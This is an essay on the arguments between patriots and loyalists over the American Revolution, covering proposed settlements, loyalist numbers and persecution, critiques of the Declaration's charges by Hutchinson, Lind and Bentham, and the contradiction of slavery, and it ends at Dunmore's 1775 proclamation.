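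Seabury wanted farmers to seek redress through New York's elected assembly. The assembly refused to endorse the Congress and sent its own complaints to London. In May 1775, before news of the fighting at Lexington arrived, the House of Commons declined to hear the remonstrance because the assembly had questioned Parliament's right to tax. Ministers thereby badly discredited their own supporters in the colonies.

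### Paying for protection

Samuel Johnson, the dictionary-maker, wrote *Taxation No Tyranny* for the British government in 1775. He had a royal pension, and ministers toned down parts of the pamphlet before publication. He argued that people who accept a government's protection agree to obey it, which includes paying taxes. Because Britain had defended the colonists against France, he thought they owed a share of the cost. He also argued that a man who emigrated had chosen to give up his vote for much more property. Johnson mocked slaveholders for demanding liberty.

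To show where the colonists' principles would lead, Samuel Johnson imagined the people of Cornwall holding their own congress and declaring independence from Parliament. His satirical comparison was weaker than he thought, because Cornwall elected 44 members of the House of Commons and the colonies elected none.

Leonard put the same argument in terms of fairness. If one part of the empire paid nothing towards its defence, the rest had to pay more, and if each part decided its own share, each would find reasons to keep it small. The problem was real, and some assemblies had kept their shares small in this way during the wars with France.

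Jefferson had already answered the main point in his *Summary View* of 1774. He argued that Britain had often helped Portugal in its wars for the sake of Portuguese trade, and nobody thought Portugal had thereby submitted to Parliament. Accepting help may create a debt, but it does not give the helper the right to set the amount and collect it. The colonists could add that they had already paid, since they had raised troops and taxes for the Seven Years' War, and British merchants profited from the restrictions on colonial trade. Parliament had refunded part of the war expense.

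In comparing the colonies to Portugal, Jefferson assumed that they were separate states, which Johnson denied. If they belonged to the same state as Britain, they owed something for its defence, but it doesn't follow that people in Britain alone should decide how much.

### Forecasts of ruin

By early 1776 the argument had moved on to independence. In *Common Sense*, Thomas Paine told Americans that their connection with Britain brought them nothing but other people's wars. He argued that France and Spain were America's enemies only because they were Britain's, and that neither would help the Americans while they still called themselves British subjects.

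Charles Inglis, an Anglican clergyman in New York, wrote a reply to *Common Sense*, but a crowd seized the first printing and burned it. He then published it in Philadelphia as *The True Interest of America Impartially Stated*. Inglis argued that Britain had so far used only part of its strength and would use all of it against an independent America. If Britain could not win, he thought, it might give Canada back to France and Florida back to Spain, leaving the Americans with powerful neighbours and no navy to defend against them. He also thought a republic unsuitable for so large a country. He agreed with the patriots that any hardship was better than slavery, but denied that slavery and independence were the only choices.

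James Chalmers, a Maryland landowner who later raised a loyalist regiment, replied to Paine in *Plain Truth*. He doubted that France and Spain, which had colonies themselves, would encourage a colonial revolt. He expected that without the Crown the colonies would slide into democracy, which he dreaded, and quarrel over land. A year earlier, Leonard had made a similar forecast that a dictator would take over the exhausted colonies and that foreign powers would then carve them up, as Russia, Prussia and Austria had carved up Poland in 1772.

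The worst of these fears did not come true. France joined the war on the American side in 1778, and Spain fought Britain from 1779. Washington gave up his command in 1783 and went home. But the fears were reasonable in early 1776, when no foreign power had promised an alliance and the Americans had almost no navy. Inglis was right that the war would be long and ruinously expensive. Paine was right about France, though France waited for an American victory at Saratoga before committing itself.

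### Three attempts at a settlement

Inglis's claim that there was another choice depended on someone being able to arrange one. Joseph Galloway, speaker of Pennsylvania's assembly, had the most detailed scheme, and on 28 September 1774 he proposed to the First Continental Congress that the colonies form a union under the Crown. Their assemblies would elect a Grand Council every three years, and the king would appoint a President General with a veto over its acts. Each colony would still run its own internal affairs. Laws affecting the colonies in general could begin in the Council or in Parliament, but would need the approval of both. In wartime the Council could grant money to the Crown without Parliament's approval.

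Galloway's plan would have given the colonists a veto over new taxes, and it offered a way out of Hutchinson's dilemma, since Parliament would have remained supreme in name. Several moderate delegates supported it. Patrick Henry objected that Britain could bribe an American legislature as easily as it bribed the Commons. Congress set the plan aside, by six colonies to five in the usual account, and later removed it from the minutes. Congress had already endorsed the resistance in Massachusetts, and many delegates preferred a boycott because one had seemed to work against the Stamp Act. The plan might well have failed in London anyway, because Parliament would have had to share a power that it had declared complete in 1766.

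The next proposals came from Britain. On 1 February 1775 the Earl of Chatham, who as William Pitt had led the country in the Seven Years' War, offered the House of Lords a bill to settle the dispute. Parliament would give up taxing the colonies without their assemblies' consent, and the colonies would acknowledge its supremacy in other matters. The Lords rejected the bill the same day. Lord North's offer, which the Commons approved on 27 February, was narrower. If a colony raised its share of the cost of defence and paid for its own civil government, Parliament would stop taxing it, except through duties to regulate trade, and would credit the proceeds of those duties to the colony.

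Lord North's 1775 proposal would have let the colonists choose which taxes to pay, but the king and Parliament had to approve the amount. North did not offer to repeal the Coercive Acts, and he addressed the colonies separately because he would not recognise Congress. At the same time, he was asking Parliament to restrict New England's trade. The offer reached most assemblies after the fighting had started. Congress rejected it on 31 July in a report by Jefferson, who complained that Parliament would suspend one way of taxing the colonists without giving up its claim to tax them. The offer might have worked if Britain had made it in 1765.

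Congress had by then made its own last appeal. John Dickinson, a Pennsylvania lawyer who still hoped for reconciliation, drafted the Olive Branch Petition, which Congress adopted on 5 July. The delegates assured George III of their loyalty and asked him to stop the fighting, arrange the repeal of the most harmful statutes and suggest a way to a lasting settlement, but they did not offer terms. The next day they adopted a declaration of their reasons for taking up arms, in which, as Patterson notes, they still denied any wish to separate from Britain.

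The petitioners' agents gave a copy to Lord Dartmouth on 21 August. George III proclaimed the colonies in rebellion two days later. He then declined to receive the petition on the throne, so nobody answered it. He regarded Congress as an illegal body and had recently learned that more than a thousand of his soldiers had been killed or wounded at Bunker Hill, outside Boston.

The king also had grounds to doubt that Congress was sincere. It had authorised an invasion of Canada in June, and the British intercepted a letter in which Adams sneered at Dickinson and wished that Congress had already built a navy and arrested the friends of the government. But Dickinson was sincere, and so were many of the delegates who voted with him. By refusing to reply, the king weakened the people in Congress who most wanted to remain his subjects. He had not tested whether they could deliver a settlement, which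 bears on whether the war was a last resort.

### How many were loyal?

The historian Robert Calhoon estimated in 2000 that 15 to 20% of adult white men were loyalists, about half of white colonists tried to stay out of the struggle, and 40 to 45% actively supported the patriots. These figures are rough, since even the lowest add up to 105%. They also leave out enslaved people, who were about a fifth of the population, and the Native nations.

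In 1968, Paul Smith estimated that loyalists were a little under a fifth of the white population. He started from about 19,000 men who enlisted in loyalist regiments and scaled the number up to include their families and the loyalists who never enlisted. The result depends heavily on his guess about how many loyalist men took up arms. Loyalists could usually enlist only where the British army was present, and some recruits probably wanted the pay. Patterson's figure of about 15% by 1778 is close to the lower estimates. He also writes that as many as 80% of the colonists came to see themselves as aggrieved and distinct from Britain, but people could feel that way without supporting a war.

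In a letter of January 1815, John Adams described Americans as divided into thirds over the French Revolution and the conflict between Britain and France in the 1790s. Popular histories often misread the passage as saying that a third of Americans supported the American Revolution, a third opposed it and a third were neutral. In 1813 he guessed, nearly forty years after the event, that about two-thirds of the people had been on the patriot side. In February 1775 he had put the patriots' majority in Massachusetts at nineteen to one and accused nearly all of the rest of selfish motives, but he was then arguing the patriots' case and had not based the figure on a count.

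### Oaths, confiscation and exile

Patriots used violence against their opponents well before the war. In January 1774 a Boston crowd dragged John Malcolm, a minor customs officer, from his house, tarred and feathered him, and carted him through the freezing streets for hours, beating him as they went. Leonard, who tells the story, admits that it began when Malcolm struck or threatened a man in the street. Malcolm petitioned the assembly for help, which let him withdraw the petition.

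In November 1775 armed horsemen from Connecticut seized Seabury at his school, took him seventy miles to New Haven and paraded him through the streets. He wrote, in an account reprinted by croton.news, that there were a hundred of them and that they beat his children to find out where he was. He was describing his lost income in the same account, so he had a motive to make the raid sound as bad as possible. Men from the same expedition went on to New York and carried off the type used by James Rivington, who had printed Seabury's pamphlets.

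The new state governments turned this pressure into law by requiring men to swear allegiance to the state and renounce the king. Under a Pennsylvania law of 1777, a man who refused could not vote, hold office, serve on a jury, sue for a debt or buy land. The law was hard on Quakers, whose religion forbade them to swear oaths or take sides in a war. That September the state's leaders exiled about twenty men, most of them Quakers, to Virginia without a trial, and two of them died there.

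Congress advised the states in November 1777 to confiscate and sell loyalists' estates. New York's legislature went further in 1779, when it named 59 people, including Inglis, took their property without trial, and condemned them to death if they returned. The patriots had complained bitterly when Parliament punished Boston by statute, but New York used a similar method to impose a heavier penalty.

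Patterson emphasises the patriots' restraint, saying that they set up no tribunals or show trials to persecute loyalists. There was no mass killing of prisoners or political opponents, as there was in France in the 1790s, and many loyalists later came back and lived in peace. But he estimates that as many as 80,000 had left by 1783. Palmer, using a lower figure of 60,000, calculated that 24 people per thousand fled the American Revolution, compared with five per thousand for the French. Britain eventually paid the exiles about £3 million, a little over a third of what they said they had lost.

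Loyalist troops burned farms and killed neighbours too, and a government at war may disarm people likely to help the enemy. This could excuse some of the oaths and arrests after April 1775, but not the attack on Malcolm or the burning of Inglis's pamphlet.

The patriots claimed to act for "the people", and Adams had quoted a demanding test of that claim from the French legal scholar Jean Barbeyrac. Barbeyrac held that the people entitled to remove a tyrant were "the greater and more judicious part of the subjects of all ranks", and that the tyranny had to be too obvious for anyone to doubt. The patriots had far more support than the loyalists, and probably had the support of most people in Massachusetts. But across the thirteen colonies they may not have had the active support of a majority even of white men, and hundreds of thousands of people plainly doubted that George III was a tyrant.

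Patriots could argue that the neutral half accepted the new governments by obeying them, but the British had said the same about colonists who obeyed Parliament. Boucher thought such obedience proved little, because people may submit when they are too weak to refuse. The treatment of loyalists makes the patriots' claim harder to believe, since neutral colonists may have felt unable to refuse. The patriots could fairly say that they had more support than Parliament, but not that the colonists were united. In January 1775 Leonard told them that their abuse of dissenters was itself "undeniable evidence that we are not unanimous".

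## July 1776: the Declaration's argument and the replies to it

Eighteen months after Leonard denied that the colonists were unanimous, Congress headed its Declaration of Independence "The unanimous Declaration of the thirteen united States of America". "Unanimous" meant that every colony had agreed, not that every colonist had. New York's delegates had abstained on 2 July because they had no permission to vote for independence, and Congress added the word only after New York agreed.

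Thomas Jefferson wrote the draft in June for a committee of five that included John Adams and Benjamin Franklin. Congress cut about a quarter of it, including a passage that blamed the king for the slave trade, and adopted the rest on 4 July. More than half of the document is a list of accusations against George III, though people now mostly remember the sentences about equality and rights. Congress needed the accusations to persuade wavering Americans and foreign governments that might help that the rebels had sufficient cause.

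### The argument in seven steps

The full text is in the US National Archives' *Declaration of Independence*. Without the rhetoric, Congress argued as follows:

1. All men are created equal and have unalienable rights, which they cannot give away. Among these are life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness.
2. People set up governments to secure these rights, and governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed.
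3. When a form of government becomes destructive of these ends, the people have a right to alter or abolish it and set up another.
4. Prudence tells them not to do this for "light and transient causes". But when "a long train of abuses and usurpations" shows a design to put them under absolute despotism, they have a right and a duty to throw the government off.
5. George III has repeatedly injured the colonists and usurped powers that were not his, always with the aim of an absolute tyranny.
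6. The colonists have petitioned the king and warned the British people, without success.
7. The colonies therefore are, and ought to be, free and independent states.

Congress presented the general principles about rights and consent as self-evident, without arguing for them, and concentrated on showing that George III had a tyrannical design. The Declaration's wording on prudence leaves unclear whether a people that overthrows a government for a trivial reason does wrong or is only unwise.

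### Where Congress followed Locke and where it did not

Much of the Declaration's argument came from John Locke. In the last chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he distinguished the dissolution of a society, usually by foreign conquest, from the dissolution of its government, which leaves the people free to set up a new one. He argued that a government dissolves when someone changes the legislature the people agreed to. A prince can do this by ruling by his own will instead of the law, by stopping the legislature from meeting or debating freely, by changing elections without the people's consent, or by handing the people over to a foreign power. A government also dissolves if the prince abandons his duties, or if he or the legislature betrays the people's trust by attacking their lives, liberty or property.

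Several of Congress's charges fit this list closely. It said the king had dissolved assemblies, interfered with representation, subjected the colonists to "a jurisdiction foreign to our constitution" and "abdicated Government here". The phrase "a long train of abuses" also comes from Locke, who used it to answer people who feared that his theory would cause constant rebellions. He thought most people put up with a great deal before they act.

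Congress departed from Locke in its list of rights, naming the pursuit of happiness where he usually named property, alongside life and liberty. Locke also held that rulers may not tax people without the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives. A strict follower of Locke could have put taxation near the top of the list of charges, but Congress put it seventeenth.

Locke had mainly defended a right to resist, but Congress called resistance a duty as well. That made a practical difference to loyalists and neutrals, because people who decline to resist do wrong if resistance is a duty, but not if it is only a right.

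The Declaration's most important departure from Locke is that he wrote about a people replacing its own government, while the Americans left Britain's government in place and withdrew from its authority. To make the theory fit, Congress described "one people" dissolving its political bands with another. Thomas Hutchinson, by then an exile in London, called this "a false hypothesis" in his *Strictures upon the Declaration of the Congress at Philadelphia*, which Teaching American History reproduces in full. He argued that colonists and Britons had always been one people under one supreme legislature, and that only this legislature could judge when a part of the empire might leave.

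Hutchinson's view would let a colony leave only with Parliament's permission, which is hard to accept if Parliament is doing the harm. But he was right that Congress had assumed the point in dispute, because a list of natural rights doesn't show that the colonists and the British were separate peoples.

### Why Congress blamed the king

The colonists had been quarrelling with Parliament for more than ten years, yet Congress never named Parliament in the Declaration. It accused the king of having "combined with others", meaning the Lords and Commons, to pass "Acts of pretended Legislation".

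This followed from the constitutional theory that Wilson and Jefferson had published in 1774. If the colonists owed allegiance only to the king, they had no bond with Parliament to dissolve and had to explain only why that allegiance had ended. In 1774, Jefferson had wanted Congress to appeal to George III as "chief magistrate of the British empire" against Parliament, which he saw as the legislature of one part of that empire (passage reproduced by Florida State University, 2026). By July 1776 the king had ignored the appeal and sent an army to enforce Parliament's laws.

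Lind, in *An Answer to the Declaration of the American Congress*, thought that blaming the king was a trick. He argued that George III had nothing to gain, because a king could not increase his own power by increasing Parliament's, and American taxes would not have raised his income. He thought the real dispute was between the king's British subjects, who paid for the empire, and his American subjects, who refused to. Congress had aimed its blow at the king, he wrote, but "the wound was intended for us". By his account, the Americans had over the years blamed first the ministers, then Parliament, then the king, and finally the British nation.

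Lind was right about George III's motives, since the king did not want to rule America without Parliament. This weakens the accusation that he personally wanted an absolute tyranny. It does less to defend him under the colonists' theory, in which he was their only lawful ruler and owed them protection from other peoples' legislatures, including Parliament.

The British government never published an official reply. Lind explained that a formal answer would treat the rebels as equals and invite foreign states to judge a domestic matter. Somebody evidently considered one, though, because a single printed copy survives of Lind's "Outlines of a Counter-Declaration", a proposed British rebuttal (printed in Armitage 2026, *Contesting the Declaration of Independence*). The government did send copies of Lind's *Answer* to General Howe, who commanded its army in America.

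### What Congress had said a year earlier

On 6 July 1775, the day after it adopted the Olive Branch Petition, Congress approved a statement of why the colonists were fighting. Printers sold it with an address to the people of Britain as *A Declaration by the representatives of the United Colonies of North-America*. Dickinson and Jefferson both worked on the text. The 1775 declaration complained of taxation without consent, courts without juries, the punishment of Boston, the changes in Massachusetts and Quebec, and Parliament's claim to make laws for the colonies in all cases. It blamed Parliament and the ministers but still referred to the king as the colonists' sovereign.

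The delegates concluded that the colonists had to choose between unconditional submission and armed resistance. They said they had not raised armies to set up independent states and would lay down their arms once the attacks and the danger of new ones had ended.

This was an argument for self-defence, and it required much less than the argument of 1776. The colonists only had to show that the British were attacking them without right and that peaceful appeals had failed. They did not have to show that they were a separate people or that the king was a tyrant.

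In July 1775 Congress already knew about nearly all of the pre-war grievances but did not think they required separation. Over the following year the king left Congress's petition unanswered, Parliament passed the Prohibitory Act, the navy burned an American town, and Britain hired German troops. Pauline Maier's *American Scripture* (1997) examines about ninety declarations that towns, counties and colonies issued in favour of independence between April and July 1776. Most focused on these recent events. Old royal vetoes and the location of assemblies mattered much less to their writers than to Congress.

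Hutchinson argued instead that the leaders had wanted independence since the conquest of Canada and had hidden this from the public. He admitted that they had no regular plan and that most colonists had been content. As evidence, he offered an American clergyman's prophecy of three independent republics, and he promised more evidence in a later letter. Some leaders probably did want independence before they admitted it. But Dickinson opposed it to the end and refused to sign the Declaration, so at least some of the professions of loyalty in 1775 were sincere.

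### The twenty-seven charges

Congress arranged its accusations roughly by who had acted.

| Charges | Subject | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Vetoes of colonial laws, treatment of assemblies, limits on immigration and land grants | The king and his governors |
| 8 to 12 | Courts, judges, customs officers and troops | The king and his ministers, partly under statutes |
| 13 to 22 | Acts of Parliament that the king approved, including taxes, changes to trials and the Coercive Acts | Parliament and the king |
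| 23 to 27 | Acts of war in 1775 and 1776, including the use of German troops and the encouragement of slave revolts and Native attacks | The king's forces and officials |

Lind counted twenty-eight because he treated the complaint about unanswered petitions as another charge.

In *A Short Review of the Declaration*, the closing pages of Lind's pamphlet, Bentham sorted the charges into four groups by the excuse available for each. He said that some concerned powers every earlier king and Parliament had used, some concerned improvements to colonial government, some concerned temporary measures against temporary evils, and the rest concerned acts of self-defence against people already in rebellion. He accused Congress of confusing the order so that readers would not notice how weak the separate charges were.

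Hutchinson found a logical problem in the charges about statutes. If Parliament had no authority in America, he said, all its acts there were usurpations, and Congress had no need to give examples. He took the examples as an attempt to show that even if Parliament had authority, it was abusing it. Lawyers often argue this way, saying for instance that a client never signed the contract and that the other side broke it anyway. Congress was therefore making two cases against Parliament, and a reader who rejects the first may still accept the second.

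### Charges with more truth than the critics allowed

Hutchinson presented his pamphlet as a letter to a lord who could not tell which events many of the Declaration's charges referred to. Congress gave no names, dates or places, so the critics had to guess, and they sometimes guessed wrong.

Congress accused the king of refusing to pass laws for "large districts of people" unless they gave up their representation. Hutchinson thought this concerned Massachusetts alone, where governors had orders to stop new towns from enlarging the House of Representatives. He called the charge a shameful falsehood, because people in a new town could keep voting with the old one. Lind added in his charge-by-charge reply, available from Distant Reader, that the policy was about thirty years old and that George III had inherited it from his grandfather.

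The charge fits Virginia better. In *A Summary View*, Jefferson had complained about the king's recent instruction forbidding the governor to approve a new county unless it agreed to have no representative. Western Virginians wanted new counties because they had to travel very far to court with all their witnesses. Under the instruction, they could get a closer court only by giving up their representation in the legislature.

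The critics also underrated the complaint that the king waited too long to call new assemblies. In 1768 the Massachusetts House sent the other colonies a letter opposing Parliament's taxes, and the king ordered the governor to dissolve the House if it would not withdraw the letter. Hutchinson wrote that Boston waited less than three months before organising an illegal convention, but the colony went without an assembly from the start of July 1768, when the House was dissolved, until the end of May 1769.

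Lind replied that the king had always had the power to dissolve legislatures, in Britain as well as America. But in Britain he needed Parliament to vote money every year, so he could not govern without it for long. After 1767 the Crown had customs revenue in America that did not depend on any assembly, so it had less reason to call a new one quickly after a dissolution.

Congress was largely right about judges. English judges had kept their posts during good behaviour since the start of the century, while the king could dismiss most colonial judges at will. Hutchinson admitted the difference and said only that a reform in England gave Americans no claim to the same reform. Lind claimed that colonial judges had served at the king's pleasure from the beginning, but New York's judges had held their posts during good behaviour for some years, until the Crown stopped the practice early in George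 III's reign.

The critics had a better answer on judges' pay. The Crown had asked the assemblies to grant judges permanent salaries, and the assemblies had refused. Lind said this left judges with "a temporary, wretched, and arbitrary" income. An assembly that votes a judge's salary each year can punish him for a ruling it dislikes. Both the king and the assemblies wanted power over the courts rather than an independent judiciary.

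### Charges that Congress exaggerated

Congress said the king had called assemblies to uncomfortable and distant places "for the sole purpose of fatiguing them". In Massachusetts the distant place was Cambridge, four miles from Boston. The governor moved the House there in 1769, after its members objected to troops in Boston, and it met at Harvard College. The members later refused to do any business until they could go back. Lind joked that no nation had ever before revolted because its representatives had to "sleep in strange beds". Hutchinson, who had kept the House in Cambridge when he was governor, wrote that the members had fatigued the governor. He was defending himself, but his account is hard to fault.

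South Carolina offers a stronger example, which neither man discussed. In 1772 Governor Montagu called the assembly to Beaufort, about seventy miles from its usual meeting place in Charleston, hoping to wear down his opponents. That fits the words of the charge. But Montagu soon sent the members back, and he seems to have acted without orders from London, so the episode is better evidence of his conduct than of George III's.

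The "swarms of Officers" that the Declaration accused of eating up the colonists' property were mostly customs men. Hutchinson put the increase at thirty or forty officers for a population of three million. Lind pointed out that the new admiralty courts had saved some defendants a long journey, and that New Yorkers had once complained about the distance. Congress could have more fairly objected to the officers' powers, since the officers received a share of what they seized.

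The charge of "transporting us beyond Seas" for trial was false. The Crown had claimed the power but had not used it against anyone in the dispute. Lind cited earlier cases to show that George III had not invented the power. After a crowd in Antigua killed the island's governor in 1710, for example, the Crown tried the ringleaders in England. Lind thought it absurd to blame the king for a law that Parliament had passed two hundred years before he was born. But George III's government had chosen to revive the law, so Congress could accurately have complained of a threat.

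### Charges that depend on who had authority

North Carolina had gone without its higher courts since 1773, and Congress blamed the king for refusing "Laws for establishing Judiciary powers". Hutchinson traced the dispute to a colonial law that let creditors seize the local property of debtors who lived elsewhere. He had seen American creditors use such laws to collect a bankrupt Englishman's debts in full while creditors in England received a few shillings in the pound. The Crown told governors not to renew these laws without its approval. North Carolina's assembly put the provision in the bill establishing its courts and refused to pass a court bill without it.

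The king was protecting British creditors, not trying to deprive North Carolinians of justice. The assembly was protecting local creditors, and each side preferred having no courts to giving way. The king's right to insist depends on whether the interests of London merchants could properly limit North Carolina's laws.

The charge about taxes was plainly true, but Hutchinson mocked its position in the list, writing that taxation "seems to have been in danger of being forgot". He thought the leaders had used the subject to alarm people and had dropped it once they wanted freedom from Parliament altogether. Lind, like Whately, listed earlier taxes that the colonists had paid. His most telling example was the sixpence a month that sailors in America had owed since Queen Anne's reign to support a seamen's hospital at Greenwich, near London. Parliament was therefore taxing Americans to support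 an English institution long before George III was born. This is good evidence of what Parliament had done, but it does not prove that the colonists ever agreed to it.

Congress also accused the king of "taking away our Charters". Hutchinson repeated Leonard's defence of the new council in Massachusetts and added that Parliament had altered no other colony's charter. Lind said that rewriting all the colonial governments would have deserved praise. He showed that earlier monarchs had taken over the governments of Maryland and Pennsylvania. He also found that the Board of Trade had repeatedly advised Parliament to take back the charters, and that John Locke was a member when it first did so.

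This weakens the view that Locke would obviously have sided with Massachusetts, but it is an incomplete precedent because Lind gives no earlier case of Parliament doing what it did to Massachusetts in 1774. In his examples, kings changed colonial governments, a statute of William III's reign threatened colonies with forfeiture if their officials disobeyed it, and a bill to regulate the chartered governments failed under Queen Anne.

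### Was there a design?

Otersen (2025), in *That Audacious Paper*, concludes that Lind and Hutchinson vindicate the king and Parliament, and that nothing described in the charges was sinister, illegal or tyrannical. This gives the two critics too much credit, because they were partisans who assumed that Parliament was supreme, and Hutchinson missed the best evidence for some of the charges. But even if most of the charges are true, they may not prove what Congress said they proved.

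A series of acts shows a design only if the acts tend in the same direction and no more innocent explanation fits them equally well. Jefferson wrote in his draft, printed in Liberty Fund's *Jefferson-Hamilton Debate*, that no single fact contradicted "the uniform Tenor of the rest". Congress wisely deleted this, because the repeals that had weakened Adams's claim of a settled plan contradicted it. Five different men had led the government since it passed the Stamp Act, and many of the other practices were older than George III's reign. Hutchinson said that earlier kings had cancelled colonial laws more often than he did.

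Locke had an answer to the point about repeals. He imagined a passenger on a ship whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, where the people on board will become slaves. Bad weather, leaks and shortages sometimes force the captain to turn aside, but he always returns to the same course, so the passenger can reasonably work out where the ship is going.

Locke compared a ruler moving toward tyranny to a captain who keeps returning to his course for Algiers, and the comparison fits part of the story very well. Parliament passed the Declaratory Act when it repealed the Stamp Act, and it kept the tea duty when it repealed the other Townshend duties. Ministers kept returning to the supremacy of Parliament, though their aim may not have been tyranny.

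Whether unlimited parliamentary supremacy amounts to "absolute despotism" depends on what tyranny means. Hutchinson took it to mean oppression. He wrote that a tyrant, in modern language, is not merely an absolute ruler but "a cruel, merciless Sovereign", and he challenged Congress to name one act in which George III had exceeded his legal powers. The charges from before the war fail by that standard. If tyranny instead means arbitrary power, Congress hardly needed to infer a secret design, because Parliament had publicly claimed such power in the Declaratory Act. Congress included the act's words near the end of the charges about Parliament, where they are easy to miss.

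Bentham thought the Americans' complaint ridiculous because, on his reading, they had never said that the government oppressed them, only that it might. Any government might misuse its power, so on this principle every subject would always have a reason to rebel. Locke would reply that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, since escape may be impossible once tyranny is complete. This is reasonable, but a right to prevent tyranny requires some evidence that the danger is close, and the colonists had little before the Coercive Acts.

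The evidence from before the war therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Congress made. George III's ministers and Parliament meant to establish legally unlimited power over the colonies, and they were willing to use it to change how the colonies governed themselves. They don't seem to have planned to rule cruelly.

### Can acts of war justify the resistance that provoked them?

The charges about the war are the most serious, and Hutchinson conceded that they would be weighty if a loyal people made them against an unprovoked king. But the colonists had already removed royal officials, set up their own government and taken up arms. He accused Congress of presenting the king's measures against the rebellion as its causes. He wrote that it was "immaterial whether they [the charges] are true or false", because rebels had forfeited their lives and any milder treatment was a favour.

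Hutchinson was right about the order of events. Nothing the British did after April 1775 can justify the militia who fought at Lexington and Concord. But he did not separate the colonists' decision to resist by force in 1775 from their decision to leave the empire in 1776. Britain's conduct of the war could be a new reason to leave, even if the colonists had been wrong to take up arms.

The argument then depends on whether the colonists were right to fight in 1775. If they were, Britain was attacking people who were defending themselves, and each further attack made a return to British rule less reasonable. Otherwise, the king was entitled to suppress the rebellion, and his use of force alone gave Congress no grounds for complaint.

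Even a government with the right to put down a rebellion can do it in the wrong way. Bentham tried to meet this objection by distinguishing punishment from self-defence. He said nobody thought that the Scottish rebels killed in battle by the Duke of Cumberland's army at Culloden in 1746 should have had a trial first. The soldiers were stopping the rebels, not punishing them. This is a good argument about battles, but it fits badly with the burning of Falmouth, a port in what is now Maine, in October 1775. A British captain told the inhabitants that he had orders to carry out "a just punishment", gave them a few hours to leave, and then burned most of the town.

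Bentham also argued that the Americans had cut off British trade, burned the king's ships and taken up arms before the king did the same to them. Some of his comparisons are poor, such as the one about trade, because the colonists had refused to buy British goods, whereas the navy seized American ships. He made better points too, asking how Congress could call life an unalienable right after invading Canada, whose people had done it no harm.

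Congress also accused the king of having "burnt our towns" without mentioning the patriots' part in the damage. Many readers would have thought of Norfolk, Virginia, which burned in January 1776. British ships and landing parties started fires along the waterfront, but patriot troops spread them and looted houses. Virginia's own government later investigated and found that the patriots had destroyed most of the town.

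### The general rule

Congress appealed to mankind, so it presumably meant its argument to apply to other peoples too. Stated generally, the argument is that a people may throw off its government when petitions have failed and a long series of acts shows that the government intends to rule without limit.

Bentham thought the principles behind this rule would abolish all government. Every law restricts somebody's liberty or pursuit of happiness, he argued, so if these rights are unalienable, nobody may stop a thief from stealing. But he misreads "unalienable", which means that the owner cannot permanently give the right up, not that the right has no limits. A man who cannot sell himself into slavery can still be imprisoned for theft. Bentham's objection does show that "liberty" and "the pursuit of happiness" are too vague to settle which restrictions are unjust, so the Declaration's case depends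 mostly on its evidence of despotism.

The rule's more serious gap is that Congress never explained who counts as a people or who decides for them that the time has come to rebel. Locke left the judgment to the people, with God as the final judge, and Congress likewise appealed to "the Supreme Judge of the world". But a minority could make the same appeal against the majority, or a district against its state.

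Within months of the Declaration, settlers between New York and New Hampshire made a similar case against New York, which claimed their land. They had long complained that New York's government favoured rival landowners and ignored their petitions. In January 1777, claiming to be a separate people, they declared independence from New York, and they soon took the name Vermont. That June, Congress resolved that its declaration of independence from Britain did not justify theirs. Vermont governed itself anyway, and Congress did not admit it as a state until 1791, after New York had accepted a payment to give up its claim.

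## 1772 to 1808: slavery, Native nations and the rebels' claim to liberty

The settlers who declared Vermont independent of New York banned adult slavery in their constitution of 1777. Slavery was still legal in all thirteen states, and enslaved people had a far greater grievance against their masters than their masters had against George III.

UMBC's *Slave, Free Black, and White Population, 1780-1830* estimates that about 566,000 Black people lived in the thirteen states in 1780, a little over a fifth of the population. A small minority were free. About 513,000 of the total lived in the South. Virginia had the most, about 221,000. In South Carolina, Black people outnumbered white people by about 97,000 to 83,000. The North had far fewer, but one in ten New Yorkers was Black.

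A study by Howard University researchers, published in The Emancipator (2026), found that 44 of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence enslaved people at some point in their lives; an earlier count found 41. The researchers added four signers who are not known to have owned anyone but who profited from slavery in other ways, for a total of 48. William Ellery of Rhode Island, for example, captained a ship that carried rum to West Africa and brought back captives. Others in this group had a much looser connection and only sold goods such as rum and coffee. The researchers found no evidence that John or Samuel Adams enslaved anyone or profited directly from slavery. James Wilson, however, held a man in slavery from about 1768, the year he wrote that Parliament could not govern people it did not represent.

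### Somerset's case and Johnson's question

In 1769 Charles Stewart, a customs official in Boston, took an enslaved man named James Somerset to London. Somerset escaped two years later, but Stewart had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of King's Bench, freed Somerset on 22 June 1772.

The court had to decide only whether an owner could detain a slave in England and send him back to the plantations, and Mansfield had been unwilling to decide even that, according to the archives of Lincoln's Inn. But his reason was sweeping. House Divided's *1772 somerset case* quotes him as saying that slavery was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". Positive law is law that some authority has laid down, as opposed to natural law or reason.

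This left slavery lawful in America, where the assemblies had passed many laws supporting it, but owners there could still find the case worrying. Parliament could one day override those laws if Hutchinson was right that it was supreme throughout the empire, but not if John Adams was right that the colonies lay outside the realm. The patriots' constitutional theory therefore suited slaveholders very well, though the patriots had not invented it to protect slavery, since they were already denying Parliament's right to tax them in 1764.

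Some enslaved people had also heard about Somerset's case. In 1774 a Virginia owner advertised for a runaway named Bacchus. The owner thought Bacchus would try to reach Britain because Bacchus knew about the case.

Samuel Johnson made the contradiction famous when he asked in *Taxation No Tyranny* why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from "the drivers of negroes". Harvard Library's *Later Johnson* attributes the line to his fierce opposition to slavery. Johnson also wrote approvingly of a proposal to free the slaves, and suggested giving them guns and land. In 1776, Hutchinson asked Congress how the southern delegates' constituents could deprive Africans of rights that were supposed to be unalienable.

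Johnson's question was fair, but it does not show that Parliament could tax the colonists. It was also awkward for the ministers who had commissioned his pamphlet, because British merchants dominated the Atlantic slave trade at the time and the Crown had vetoed attempts by Virginia's assembly to restrict it.

### Dunmore's offer and two passages in the Declaration

Virginia's royal governor, Lord Dunmore, threatened several times in the spring of 1775 to free and arm slaves against the patriot militia, according to the Social Welfare History Project's *Lord Dunmore’s Proclamation*. By June he had fled his capital for a warship. On 7 November, *Lord Dunmore's Proclamation (1775)* declared free all servants and slaves "appertaining to Rebels" who were "able and willing to bear Arms" and joined the king's troops.

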